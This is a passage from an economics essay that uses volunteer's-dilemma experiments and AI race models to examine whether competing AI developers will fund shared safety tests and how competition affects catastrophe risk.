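A subject with a negative δ dislikes paying by more than the money it costs. In the other version, a subject suffers a loss γ whenever somebody else has paid too, and the gain becomes

B(1 − p)^(n−1) − c − γ[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)].

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one other player pays. This chance is higher in large groups, so a dislike of duplicates discourages payment more there. In both versions, p is the average payment rate across subjects with different tastes, and each subject responds noisily to that average.

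The next table shows the rates that *Application* reports for the two versions. The chances of failure follow from these rates if each group is drawn at random from all subjects.

| Players (n) | Pleasure in paying: average chance that each pays | Dislike of duplicates: average chance that each pays | Pleasure in paying: chance that nobody pays | Dislike of duplicates: chance that nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
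| 2 | 52% | 56% | 23% | 19% |
| 3 | 41% | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| 6 | 28% | 26% | 14% | 17% |
| 9 | 23% | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 12 | 20% | 17% | 6% | 11% |

The computer code printed in the chapter has a sign error in both extensions. It deducts 20 cents from each player after a failure, whereas the experiment paid each player 20 cents. The chapter's estimates of the tastes are therefore unreliable. Its average rates of payment are safer to use because they are within a couple of percentage points of those Goeree and colleagues obtained.

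The rate of payment in three-player groups is 41% in both versions, which suggests that subjects did pay less than half the time. At that rate, the chance that neither of the other two pays is 35%, so paying is worth 28 cents on average and costs 20. Paying is therefore the better choice, but subjects seem to have usually decided against it. Random mistakes of the kind that QRE allows can't explain this. The subjects must have had some other reason to wait, such as disliking duplicate payments or overestimating how often the others would pay.

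This changes the predictions for small groups considerably. Nash equilibrium predicts that a pair fails 6% of the time and simple QRE predicts 11%, but the versions with personal tastes imply about 20%. Large groups still do much better than the Nash prediction. When research is cheap, the standard theory may therefore be too optimistic about small groups, which are the most like today's frontier industry.

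A separate experiment with the same payoffs supports the same conclusion. In *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, Healy and Pate (2009) had 144 undergraduates play 24 rounds in pairs or groups of six, with new groups every round. Costs were 20 or 60 cents and changed between rounds. In some sessions, subjects knew all the costs in their group but not who had which. When everyone's cost was 20 cents, subjects there paid 51% of the time in pairs and 26% in groups of six. These rates imply that about 24% of pairs and 17% of groups of six had no payer.

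When everyone's cost was 60 cents, the rates were 37% in pairs and 21% in sixes. The cost ratio is then 0.75, and the Nash rates are 25% and 6%. So subjects paid too rarely in pairs when it was cheap and too often when it was expensive. A λ of 4 per dollar gives 39% and 20% for the expensive rounds, which is close, but 61% and 38% for the cheap ones, which is much too high. With the λ of 11 from the earlier experiment, the model gives 33% and 12% for the expensive rounds and 67% and 31% for the cheap ones. No single λ fits all four rates well, because the subjects responded less to the cost than the model requires. (They may have carried habits over from rounds in which costs differed within the group, so this is not a clean test.)

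A rival explanation makes the cost irrelevant. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* applies an idea of the economists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein (1998), in which players do not calculate expected payoffs at all. In the simplest version, a player tries each option once and then picks the one that turned out better. The player picks paying only if nobody else paid on the occasion when they tried waiting, which gives

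p = (1 − p)^(n−1).

The rule's solutions for groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 are 50%, 38%, 25%, 19% and 16%. Although the rule has no free parameter, these are close to the rates in the table above, and closest to those in the version with a dislike of duplicates. The chance that nobody pays is p(1 − p), which falls from 25% in pairs to 13% in groups of twelve, so random errors may not be the only reason larger groups fail less often. But the rule cannot fully explain how people behave, because Healy and Pate's subjects paid less often when paying cost more.

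Nash equilibrium still has some support in groups of a fixed size. In *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, Bolle and Spiller (2016) ran games with four players and a cost ratio of 0.4, in which the group needed one, two, three or four payers. Members had different costs and benefits but the same ratio, and they paid at almost the same rates, as the theory predicts. If companies behaved this way, a large developer with twice the cost and twice the benefit of a small one would be equally likely to pay. A mixture of several kinds of player fitted the results of all the games, with about half of play following a symmetric Nash equilibrium, which is the mixed equilibrium in the volunteer's dilemma. However, every group had four members, so the experiment could not test the prediction that larger groups fail more often.

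Bolle and Spiller also found that subjects were more likely to pay if their payment had been decisive in the previous round, or would have been had they paid, even though they now had new partners. In the volunteer's dilemma, these are the subjects who saw that nobody else had paid. In a QRE, players' beliefs are correct, so the result of one round should not change their behaviour.

### One decision in groups of up to a hundred

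Players who repeat a game 20 times can learn from their mistakes, but in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, 648 subjects in Amsterdam and Valencia each made only one decision. They had just finished an unrelated experiment on asset prices and had not known that another would follow. Each member of a group received 10 euros if at least one member paid, and nothing otherwise. Paying cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others, so the cost ratios were 0.5 and 0.8. Groups had 3, 15, 39 or about 100 members, and subjects knew the size of their group.

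The table shows how many subjects paid. The QRE columns use λ = 2.5 per 10 euros, which is close to the best single value for all eight combinations of size and cost.

| Players (n) | Cost 5 euros: share who paid | Nash | QRE | Cost 8 euros: share who paid | Nash | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 41% | 20% | 11% | 31% |
| 15 | 20% | 4.8% | 23% | 11% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 39 | 23% | 1.8% | 22% | 23% | 0.6% | 12% |
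| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 22% | 18% | 0.2% | 12% |

Subjects paid far more often than the Nash rate in all the larger groups. Kopányi-Peuker found no significant difference in the groups of 39, but used a signed-rank test, which is poorly suited to yes-or-no choices. Each of those groups had nine payers, while Nash play would have produced fewer than one on average.

All 16 of the larger groups had at least one payer. Under Nash play, about half of them would have had no payer at the lower cost, and about four-fifths at the higher cost. The result for the groups of 15 at the higher cost was partly luck. If each player pays 11% of the time, about one such group in six should have no payer, and six groups would all have a payer only about a third of the time. Among the three-player groups, 33% had no payer at the lower cost and 59% had none at the higher cost.

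The extra payments left the larger groups better off than Nash play would have. At the higher cost, groups of 15 earned about 4.6 times the expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium, and 96% of what they would have earned with a single payer. In the group of 103 with the lower cost, about 22 people paid, and 21 of those payments were wasted. The group still earned 90% of the maximum, because the waste was spread over many people who each received 10 euros. The three-player groups earned only 61% of the maximum at the lower cost and 34% at the higher one.

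QRE explains the main pattern in the larger groups. It predicts that the payment rate levels off at about 22% when paying costs 5 euros, and the observed rates were 20%, 23% and 21%. This floor on noisy payment explains why the groups of 39 and about 100 had no difficulty finding a payer.

The model does worse on the effect of cost. In the largest groups, it predicts that raising the cost from 5 to 8 euros will cut the rate of payment by nearly half. Except in groups of three, the observed difference was small and not statistically significant. Subjects in groups of three paid less often than the model predicts at either cost. A higher λ would fit them better but would fit the large groups worse.

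Group size also had an irregular effect. Under QRE with a fixed λ, the rate of payment can only fall as the group grows. At the higher cost, the observed rate fell from 20% in groups of three to 11% in groups of 15, then rose to 23% in the group of 39. That rise is weak evidence against the model, because only nine people paid in the group of 39 and the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.08). Kopányi-Peuker also describes the effect as non-monotonic in the published version of the study, which compares the results with Nash equilibrium, QRE and procedural rationality.

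The rule of trying each option once, which worked well in small groups, fails here. It predicts payment rates of 7% in groups of 39 and about 3% in groups of 100. Subjects who made only one decision could not try each option, so perhaps the rule was never a fair description of them.

A 1995 experiment by the sociologist Axel Franzen gave similar results. Holt reports in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* that at a cost ratio of 0.5, the rate of payment fell from 65% in pairs to 25% in groups of seven. In groups of 9 to 101 it stayed between 20% and 35% with no clear trend. The chance of failure was 12% in pairs and practically zero in groups of 21 or more, and Holt suggests noise as the reason. Franzen's 203 subjects filled in a questionnaire and joined groups only afterwards. The rates are imprecise because there were only about 25 people for each group size. Both theories predict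 50% for pairs at this cost ratio, and the difference from the observed 65% could easily be due to chance.

Some people always paying may be a more accurate description than everyone paying at random. If a fifth of the population always paid and nobody else did, three-player groups would succeed 49% of the time and groups of 15 about 97%. Kopányi-Peuker's results look roughly like this, though some other members of the three-player groups clearly paid because the cost was lower. Bergstrom and colleagues found a similar proportion of subjects who preferred to be the one who helped. One decision per person is not enough to distinguish a population in which a fifth always pay from one in which everyone pays a fifth of the time.

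When asked for their reasons, participants who paid in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment agreed more strongly that they wanted to secure some earnings for themselves than that they wanted to make everybody better off. Securing earnings was a poor reason to pay in a group of a hundred, since somebody else was almost certain to pay. Those who did not pay mostly said they expected others to, and few said they were worried about ending up worse off than the rest of the group. People do not always report their motives accurately, but the answers suggest that wrong beliefs about others explain some of the choices. QRE rules this out by assuming that beliefs are correct, which is a strong assumption for people who play once and never see a result.

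### What student subjects can show about companies

Experiments with students who know the exact payoffs and cannot agree on who pays are a reasonable test of the mixed Nash equilibrium, and its predictions fail for large groups. This is a good reason to doubt the argument that adding developers makes it steadily more likely that nobody funds a safety test. But the experiments give little reason for optimism about the present industry, because the groups that always succeeded had at least 15 members. Groups of two and three often failed at every cost ratio tested.

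The λ measured in one group of students does not apply even to another group of students. It was about 11 per dollar in the repeated game and about 0.25 per euro in the one-shot game. Multiplying λ by the benefit B brings the estimates closer, but λB was still about 9 in the repeated game and 2.5 in the one-shot game. Practice may explain part of the gap. Each decision about a new safety test is probably more like the one-shot game, because the danger and the cost to the company differ every time.

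For the five developers with a cost ratio of 0.2, QRE predicts that the chance nobody builds the test is about 9% when λB is 9 and about 6% when λB is 2.5. The mixed Nash equilibrium gives 13%, and the rule of trying each option once gives 20%. The choice of model therefore affects the prediction more here than the value of λ does. The rule of trying each option once, which predicts the most failures, also came closest to the rates for small groups in the repeated experiment.

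The people who decide for companies may also respond differently from the average student. Kopányi-Peuker found that subjects who had studied economics paid less often. After adjustment for group size, cost, gender and other characteristics, their odds of paying were less than half those of other students. This accounted for most of the difference in payment rates between Amsterdam, where 67% of subjects had an economics background, and Valencia, where 18% did. The result does not show whether economics teaches people to wait or attracts people who would wait anyway. Either way, an executive who has to justify a $20 million payment to a finance department is probably more like the subjects who had studied economics. If so, the average student's payment rate overestimates how often companies would pay.

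A developer's wish for a good reputation could have the opposite effect, acting like a positive δ in the model. The student data can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, because the subjects were anonymous and nobody outside the laboratory knew who had paid.

In the laboratory, the other members of the group could not identify a subject who nearly always paid, so they could not adjust to that person's behavior. Developers could recognize such a rival and leave the paying to it. They would then depend entirely on that developer and could be slow to react if it lost interest or ran short of money.

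Companies can also wait to see what others do, while these subjects had to decide simultaneously. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited them all. About 84% of the groups succeeded, more than the Nash prediction, but in roughly two-thirds of the successes the investment came in the last moments. Waiting didn't reduce the benefit as long as someone invested before the deadline, whereas a safety test loses some of its value if it arrives after the models are in use.

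## Experiments in which one player can pay more cheaply

Developers differ in how much a safety test would cost them and how much they would gain from it. One may already employ engineers who build such tests, which lowers its cost c. Another may sell to hospitals and banks and have more to lose from an accident, which raises its benefit B. Either difference lowers the developer's cost ratio r = c/B. Counterintuitively, the mixed Nash equilibrium predicts that the developer with the lowest ratio is the least likely to pay.

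### Who pays in theory

Suppose, again with invented figures, that two developers would each gain $100 million from a test. One has suitable staff and could build it for $10 million, while the other would have to spend $40 million. With the benefit set to 1, the costs are 0.1 and 0.4.

In a mixed equilibrium, each developer must be indifferent between paying and waiting. The low-cost developer is indifferent if its rival waits 10% of the time, because a payment of 0.1 then prevents an expected loss of 0.1. The high-cost developer is indifferent if its rival waits 40% of the time. So the high-cost developer pays with probability 90% and the low-cost developer with probability 60%. In general, for two players,

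p₁ = 1 − r₂ and p₂ = 1 − r₁.

Each player's probability of paying depends only on the other player's cost ratio. If a grant cut the low-cost developer's cost from $10 million to $5 million, that developer would still pay 60% of the time, but its rival's rate would rise to 95%.

*Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) gives the example of three people who see somebody drowning in a lake. Only one of them can swim, but in the mixed equilibrium the two non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer.

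With more than two players, this kind of equilibrium may not exist. The general formula is

1 − pᵢ = (r₁r₂…rₙ)^(1/(n−1)) / rᵢ,

and the right-hand side can be greater than 1. If three players have a cost ratio of 0.2 and three have 0.6, each low-cost player would have to wait 140% of the time. The equilibria that remain have some players who never pay.

As with equal players, the game also has equilibria in which one particular player always pays. In the example, the developers together get $190 million if the low-cost developer pays and $160 million if the high-cost developer does. Their expected total in the mixed equilibrium is only $150 million.

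Diekmann considered two reasons to expect the low-cost player to pay. The first was the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that people who cannot communicate often settle on the option that stands out, which here is for the low-cost player to pay. The second was risk dominance, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion for choosing between equilibria. For each equilibrium of a two-player game, one multiplies what each player would lose by departing from it alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant.

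When the low-cost developer pays, it would lose 0.9 by stopping and its rival would lose 0.4 by paying as well, so the product of the losses is 0.36. When the high-cost developer pays, the losses are 0.6 and 0.1, and the product is 0.06. The first equilibrium has the larger product, so it can hold when the developers are less sure of what the other will do. The low-cost developer should pay unless it is more than 90% sure that its rival will, while the high-cost developer can safely wait once it is more than 60% sure.

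In any two-player volunteer's dilemma, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which the player with the lower cost ratio pays. Diekmann extended the claim to games with one low-cost player and any number of equal high-cost players, using a proof that Selten sketched, and conjectured that people would tend to play this equilibrium.

QRE gives nearly the same answer by different reasoning. Suppose λ is 5 and each developer first expects the other to pay half the time. For the low-cost developer, paying is then worth 0.4 more than waiting, and for the high-cost one, 0.1 more, so they pay 88% and 62% of the time. But if the high-cost developer expects its rival to pay 88% of the time, it does better to wait, and its rate drops to 20%. This gives the low-cost developer even more reason to pay. The rates settle at 98% for the low-cost developer and 13% for the high-cost one.

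| Prediction | Low-cost developer pays | High-cost developer pays | Nobody pays | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash | 60% | 90% | 4.0% | $150 million |
| Cheapest always pays | 100% | 0% | 0% | $190 million |
| QRE (λ = 5) | 98% | 13% | 1.8% | $181 million |

At λ = 5, this is the only QRE. Another, in which the high-cost developer nearly always pays, appears once λ reaches about 12. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, 2019) cites a result by Theodore Turocy that, in two-player games like this one, the QRE that begins with coin-tossing ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium as λ rises. For equal players, the QRE in which both pay at the same rate ends at the mixed equilibrium instead. So for an unequal pair, QRE amounts to a noisy version of the prediction that the lower-cost player pays.

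### Diekmann's test

Diekmann recruited 328 students at the University of Mannheim and had each make one decision in one of ten versions of the game. Diekmann analyzed only the 301 who correctly worked out their own payoffs. The benefit was 100 points, worth 10 German marks, and only the costs and the number of players varied. The table covers the versions with unequal costs. Its QRE columns use the λ that Kawagoe and colleagues later estimated from these data, about 3 per 100 points.

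| Players and costs | Low-cost: share who paid | Mixed Nash | QRE | High-cost: share who paid | Mixed Nash | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two: 40 and 50 | 67% | 50% | 66% | 45% | 60% | 38% |
| Two: 10 and 50 | 95% | 50% | 88% | 19% | 90% | 24% |
| Two: 20 and 80 | 84% | 20% | 89% | 7% | 80% | 11% |
| Five: one at 40, four at 50 | 30% | 0.6% | 38% | 56% | 20% | 30% |

The mixed equilibrium predicts behavior in pairs badly. When the costs were 20 and 80, low-cost players paid about twelve times as often as high-cost players, whereas the equilibrium predicted that high-cost players would pay four times as often as low-cost players. QRE's predictions are within ten percentage points of every observed rate for pairs.

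In groups of five, the high-cost students paid more often than the low-cost ones, which neither QRE nor risk dominance predicts. Diekmann suspected a fluke. Among students with a cost of 50, 56% paid when one of their four partners had a cost of 40, compared with only 28% when all five players had a cost of 50. Even the mixed equilibrium predicts a rise only from 16% to 20%. There were only 27 students in each role, and Diekmann called for a replication.

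Diekmann also asked each student for a decision without matching them into groups, so the data show what people do when they imagine the other players' choices and have no chance to learn from results.

### Known and hidden costs

*Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment* (Healy and Pate, 2018) gives the full account of their experiment with costs of 20 and 60 cents. Healy and Pate matched their subjects. When costs differed within a group, half its members had the low cost and half the high one. In the sessions that hid the costs, subjects knew only their own cost and the odds of each cost for the others.

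A successful group received $1.00 per member and a group with no payer received nothing, so the cost ratios were 0.2 and 0.6. (In 2009, Healy and Pate had given the payoff after a failure as 20 cents, which would make the ratios 0.25 and 0.75. With the later figures, the mixed Nash rates for equal costs are 80% and 40% in pairs and 28% and 10% in sixes, and still no single λ fits those rounds.)

The next table shows the rounds in which costs differed. For groups of six, the Nash column shows the equilibrium in which high-cost players never pay and the three low-cost players choose at random. The QRE column uses a λ of 4 per dollar.

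| Group size and own cost | Costs known: share who paid | Nash, low-cost players pay | QRE | Costs hidden: share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 20 cents | 92% | 100% | 94% | 77% |
| Two, 60 cents | 16% | 0% | 10% | 38% |
| Six, 20 cents | 53% | 55% | 48% | 56% |
| Six, 60 cents | 7% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

The mixed equilibrium for pairs, which predicts rates of 40% and 80%, is again far off. The other two theories both do well when costs are known, and neither is clearly better. In groups of six, the low-cost players paid much more often than the high-cost ones, so the reversal that Diekmann found in groups of five did not recur. However, Healy and Pate's groups differed from Diekmann's in having three low-cost players and a much wider gap in costs.

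Pairs did better when one player's cost was raised. The rates of payment imply that nobody paid in 24% of pairs when both members had a cost of 20 cents, but in only 7% when one member's cost was 60 cents instead. They also imply that pairs with equal low costs earned $1.32 on average, while unequal pairs earned $1.59. The difference in cost made it clear who should pay. Two equally capable developers may therefore be more likely to leave a cheap test unfunded than a strong developer and a weak one.

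This works only if the players know who has the lower cost. When Healy and Pate hid the costs, low-cost subjects with high-cost partners paid less often and their partners paid more often, and the implied chance that neither would pay doubled to about 15%. But hiding costs helped when both members of a pair had a low cost. Each then paid 80% of the time, and about 4% of pairs would have had no payer, compared with 24% when both could see that their costs were equal.

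Overall, subjects paid more often when costs were hidden, 46.5% of the time instead of 37.5%. But failures rose from 18.5% to 21% in pairs and from 14% to about 19% in groups of six, and average earnings fell. The extra payments often came from the wrong people or duplicated someone else's.

If developers published what safety work costs them, a large gap would single out a likely payer, but nearly equal costs would give every developer a reason to wait for another to pay. In theory, private costs matter less in large groups. Battaglini and Palfrey (2025) prove in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* that as the group grows, every member's expected payoff approaches that of a member with the lowest possible cost. A frontier industry with a handful of developers is far from that limit.

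The data also help test whether a fixed share of people always pay. In Healy and Pate's pairs, 17% of subjects paid every time their cost was low, but only 1% paid every time it was high. In groups of six, 4% paid every time their cost was low, and none did when it was high. Most subjects who always paid at the low cost therefore didn't always pay at the high one, so a developer with a reputation for paying might stop if its costs rose.

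Subjects also reacted to the previous round, which QRE does not account for. Those who had benefited without paying in one round were 7 percentage points less likely to pay in the next, even though they had new partners.

### Level-k reasoning and inequality aversion

Other theories besides QRE also predict that a low-cost player pays more often. Kawagoe and colleagues compared QRE with two of them, using Diekmann's data and their own experiment.

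Level-k reasoning drops the assumption that players have correct beliefs. A level-0 player tosses a coin to decide whether to pay. A level-1 player best responds to a level-0 player, a level-2 player best responds to a level-1 player, and so on. In the example with costs of 0.1 and 0.4, two level-1 developers would both pay, because each believes there is a 50% chance that the other will wait. Two level-2 developers would each expect the other to pay, so nobody would build the test.

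In the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, players dislike having less than others and, usually less strongly, dislike having more. A player who pays alone ends up with less than the rest. In the example, the low-cost developer would still pay alone unless being a dollar behind bothered it as much as losing $9, while the high-cost developer would refuse once it bothered it as much as losing $1.50. The dislike of having less therefore also favours the outcome in which the low-cost player pays.

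Kawagoe and colleagues ran their experiment in 2016 with students at Chuo University in Japan. Low-cost players paid 200 yen and high-cost players 400. Three sessions used pairs, three used groups of one low-cost and two high-cost players, and three used groups of two low-cost players and one high-cost player. Each student made one decision per game. The benefits varied, but the low-cost players had the lower cost ratio in all nine sessions.

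The researchers scored each theory on how well it fitted the choices, with lower scores being better, and added a penalty of two points for every parameter they estimated.

| Theory | Score on Diekmann's data | Score on the 2016 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| QRE | 253.9 | 406.7 |
| Inequality aversion | 256.0 | 410.4 |
| Level 1 | 288.3 | 413.6 |
| Level 2 | 317.5 | 422.8 |
| Mixed Nash | 560.8 | 474.6 |

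QRE has the best score in both columns. Kawagoe and colleagues added the same logit noise to every theory except the mixed equilibrium, so their model of inequality aversion is QRE with two extra parameters, and it becomes ordinary QRE if nobody minds inequality. In their own experiment, the estimates of both parameters were close to zero. The comparison therefore shows that adding a dislike of inequality does not usefully improve QRE here, rather than that QRE beats a separate theory. The scores are better evidence against level-k reasoning, particularly on Diekmann's data, although the researchers assumed that everyone reasoned at the same level, and a mixture of levels might have scored better.

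The comparison allowed no noise in the mixed equilibrium, which exaggerates how much worse it fit the data. The comparison also left out the most interesting alternative, the equilibrium in which the cheapest player always pays. Without some allowance for error, that equilibrium gives zero probability to many choices that people made. Kawagoe and colleagues rejected it on other grounds, because the outcome in which only a low-cost player paid was often less common than the equilibrium predicts.

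A fairer version would let every player depart from this equilibrium at the same rate. The single rate that best fits Diekmann's pairs is about 20%. But departures were much more common when the costs were close together. With costs of 40 and 50, 39% of students did the opposite of what the equilibrium requires, compared with 11% for costs of 10 and 50 and 12% for costs of 20 and 80. QRE gives 36%, 17% and 11% respectively. This is the strongest evidence here for noisy best responses, because it concerns how the mistakes vary with the costs and not just which player pays more often.

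### When cost and benefit point to different players

In three sessions of the 2016 experiment, all players had the same benefit, while in the other six the high-cost players had a larger benefit. The results look different when these two sets are separated. The table pools the choices in each set and compares them with the rates that Kawagoe and colleagues calculated from their QRE estimate.

| Sessions | Low-cost: share who paid | QRE | High-cost: share who paid | QRE |
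|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same benefit (three) | 68% | 66% | 27% | 29% |
| High-cost players gain more (six) | 47% | 53% | 50% | 45% |

When only the cost differed, low-cost players paid far more often than high-cost players. When high-cost players also had more to gain, the two types paid about equally often. QRE predicts this narrowing, but it also predicts that low-cost players should still pay more often in all six of these sessions. High-cost players paid more often in five of them, though this could be chance because each session had only 10 to 15 groups.

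This qualifies the prediction that the developer with the most safety staff or the most to lose will pay most often. If one company has both the most staff and the most to lose, QRE and the cheapest-pays equilibrium both predict that it will usually pay, and the experiments with pairs support them. But a specialised laboratory may be able to build a test cheaply while a much larger company has more to lose from an accident. In the cheapest-pays equilibrium, the one with the lower cost ratio still pays, even if the difference is tiny. Participants in the experiments did not manage this, and companies would have to estimate the ratios before they could compare them.

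The theories would be easier to tell apart if one developer's cost changed but the same developer still had the lower cost. For example, the low-cost developer's cost could rise from $10 million to $30 million, still below its rival's $40 million. In the cheapest-pays equilibrium, neither developer's behavior changes. In the mixed equilibrium, the low-cost developer's chance of paying stays at 60%, while its rival's falls from 90% to 70%. Under QRE with λ = 5, the low-cost developer's chance of paying falls from 98% to 94%, its rival's rises from 13% to 16%, and the chance that nobody pays rises from 1.8% to 5.2%.

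The mixed equilibrium is easy to test in this way, because a subsidy to one developer should change only what the other does. Distinguishing QRE from the cheapest-pays equilibrium is much harder, since no analyst could detect a change of four percentage points in a few decisions by a few companies. Unfunded tests and duplicate payments are more promising evidence. Under QRE, both should be more common where several developers have similar cost ratios, whereas there would be hardly any of either if the cheapest developer always paid. To check this, an analyst would need the developers' internal cost estimates and a list of tests that they considered but did not build.

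Comparing several kinds of research would also help. One developer may be able to build tests for dangerous biological knowledge at the lowest cost, while another may be able to do the same for tools that inspect a model's internal workings. If the payer changed with the type of research, cost would be a plausible explanation. If the same developer paid every time, even for work a rival could do more cheaply, a preference for paying or concern for its reputation would explain this better than any of these equilibria.

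## Race models in which paying for safety costs a developer its lead

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that a developer can pay for a safety test without losing its place in the race. Race models, the usual explanation for neglected safety, instead assume that a developer falls behind if it spends more on safety than its rivals. They therefore predict that developers will spend too little on safety even when none of them is waiting for a rival to pay.

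*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of a race in which safety puts a developer at a disadvantage. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

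Suppose there are n teams, and none knows its own skill or anyone else's. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win. It also makes a disaster more likely, but only in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in n. So the more teams there are, the less a team's own cuts add to the risk of disaster. If skill varies over the same range as safety, and each team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, the Nash equilibrium level of safety is 1/n. The risk of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams can see each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

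*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share the industry's resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed and the risk rises.

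Above a critical number of firms, firms race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Whether extra resources per firm raise or lower the risk depends on the same cutoff. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they may reduce the risk, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

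### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The economist Li Gan built a numerical model of such a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power (compute) among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5%, so each developer chooses only the constant share that goes to capability research.

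More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time and makes later models less dangerous. A developer that goes more slowly therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it.

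| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three race, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

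The common rule is the single research share that would maximise the three developers' total payoff. That share is 0.06%, which would nearly halt capability research. It is hard to imagine developers keeping to this for almost six years while facing foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. The version with a 12-month limit is probably a better guide to what a rule could achieve.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, taken from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The model's result is the difference between outcomes in the race and outcomes under the common rule.

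That distance depends on how much safety a developer demands before it will accept another month of delay. If d is the monthly discount rate, a racing developer accepts the month only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

nd + κ(n − 1)π.

Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% risk. The first term contains n because each developer counts only the hazard from its own models, a third of the total, while under a common rule all of it counts. The second term is the contest for the prize, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning. With d at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the two terms add up to about 8.3% a month, whereas 0.25% is enough under the common rule.

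Most of the 8.3% comes from the contest. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would drop from 75% to 12%, which would close 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if the developers first counted all the hazard they cause, removing the contest afterwards would close only 39% of the gap. Because the two effects multiply, neither figure is the contest's true share, and Gan also reports their average, 65%. When the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

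The contest's large share is also partly circular. Gan assumed that racing developers put 50% of compute into capability research and then chose the κ that makes them do so, so the contest has to account for whatever the other forces cannot. The calculation shows how strong the contest must be if developers race that fast, but it doesn't measure the contest's actual strength.

A developer that finishes at date T wins the prize with a probability proportional to e^(−κT). This formula resembles the logit rule for noisy choices, with κ in place of λ and arrival dates in place of payoffs, but here the only randomness is in who wins. The developers play exact best responses to one another, so the outcome is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

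### Why one developer's restraint achieves so little

Gan also calculated the effect of one developer adopting the common rule's 0.06% while its two rivals choose freely. The rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one from a rule that binds all three. Most of the reduction comes from the restrained developer's own models, which now add little hazard. If the rivals had not slowed at all, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%.

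Gan's payoff formula can also be used to calculate each developer's expected payoff. If a developer's value without the prize is set to 1, the prize is worth 3. In the race, each developer can expect 0.48 after allowing for catastrophe and discounting. A developer that holds back alone finishes about four years after its rivals, has roughly a 1% chance of the prize, and can expect 0.38, while each rival can expect about 1.0. Under a common rule, each of the three could expect about 1.6.

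So the rivals more than double their payoff, while the developer that made this possible loses a fifth of its own. The lower risk alone would have raised its payoff from 0.48 to 0.82, a benefit of 0.34, but arriving late and losing the prize then lowered it by 0.45. Dividing this loss by the benefit gives a cost ratio r of about 1.3, whereas r is always below 1 in the volunteer's dilemma. Here, the developer does better to race even if it knows both rivals will race too.

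Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by a single firm. In their model, if one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, the response to slight restraint depends on the prize. With n developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times the rest of a developer's value, and speed up if it is worth less. For three developers the threshold is 3, which equals the baseline prize, so rivals do not respond. For four it is 8, so with the same prize they would speed up. Nobody knows how large the prize is, so it is unclear whether real rivals would slow down or speed up.

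In Gan's model, each developer chooses one speed for the whole period and cannot react to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at every moment while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. Equally capable firms both pause if they are only a little above the safe level, and race if they are far above it. Both firms can therefore hold back without a rule, but only if they start early enough. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has likewise said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

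### Slowing down and paying for shared research

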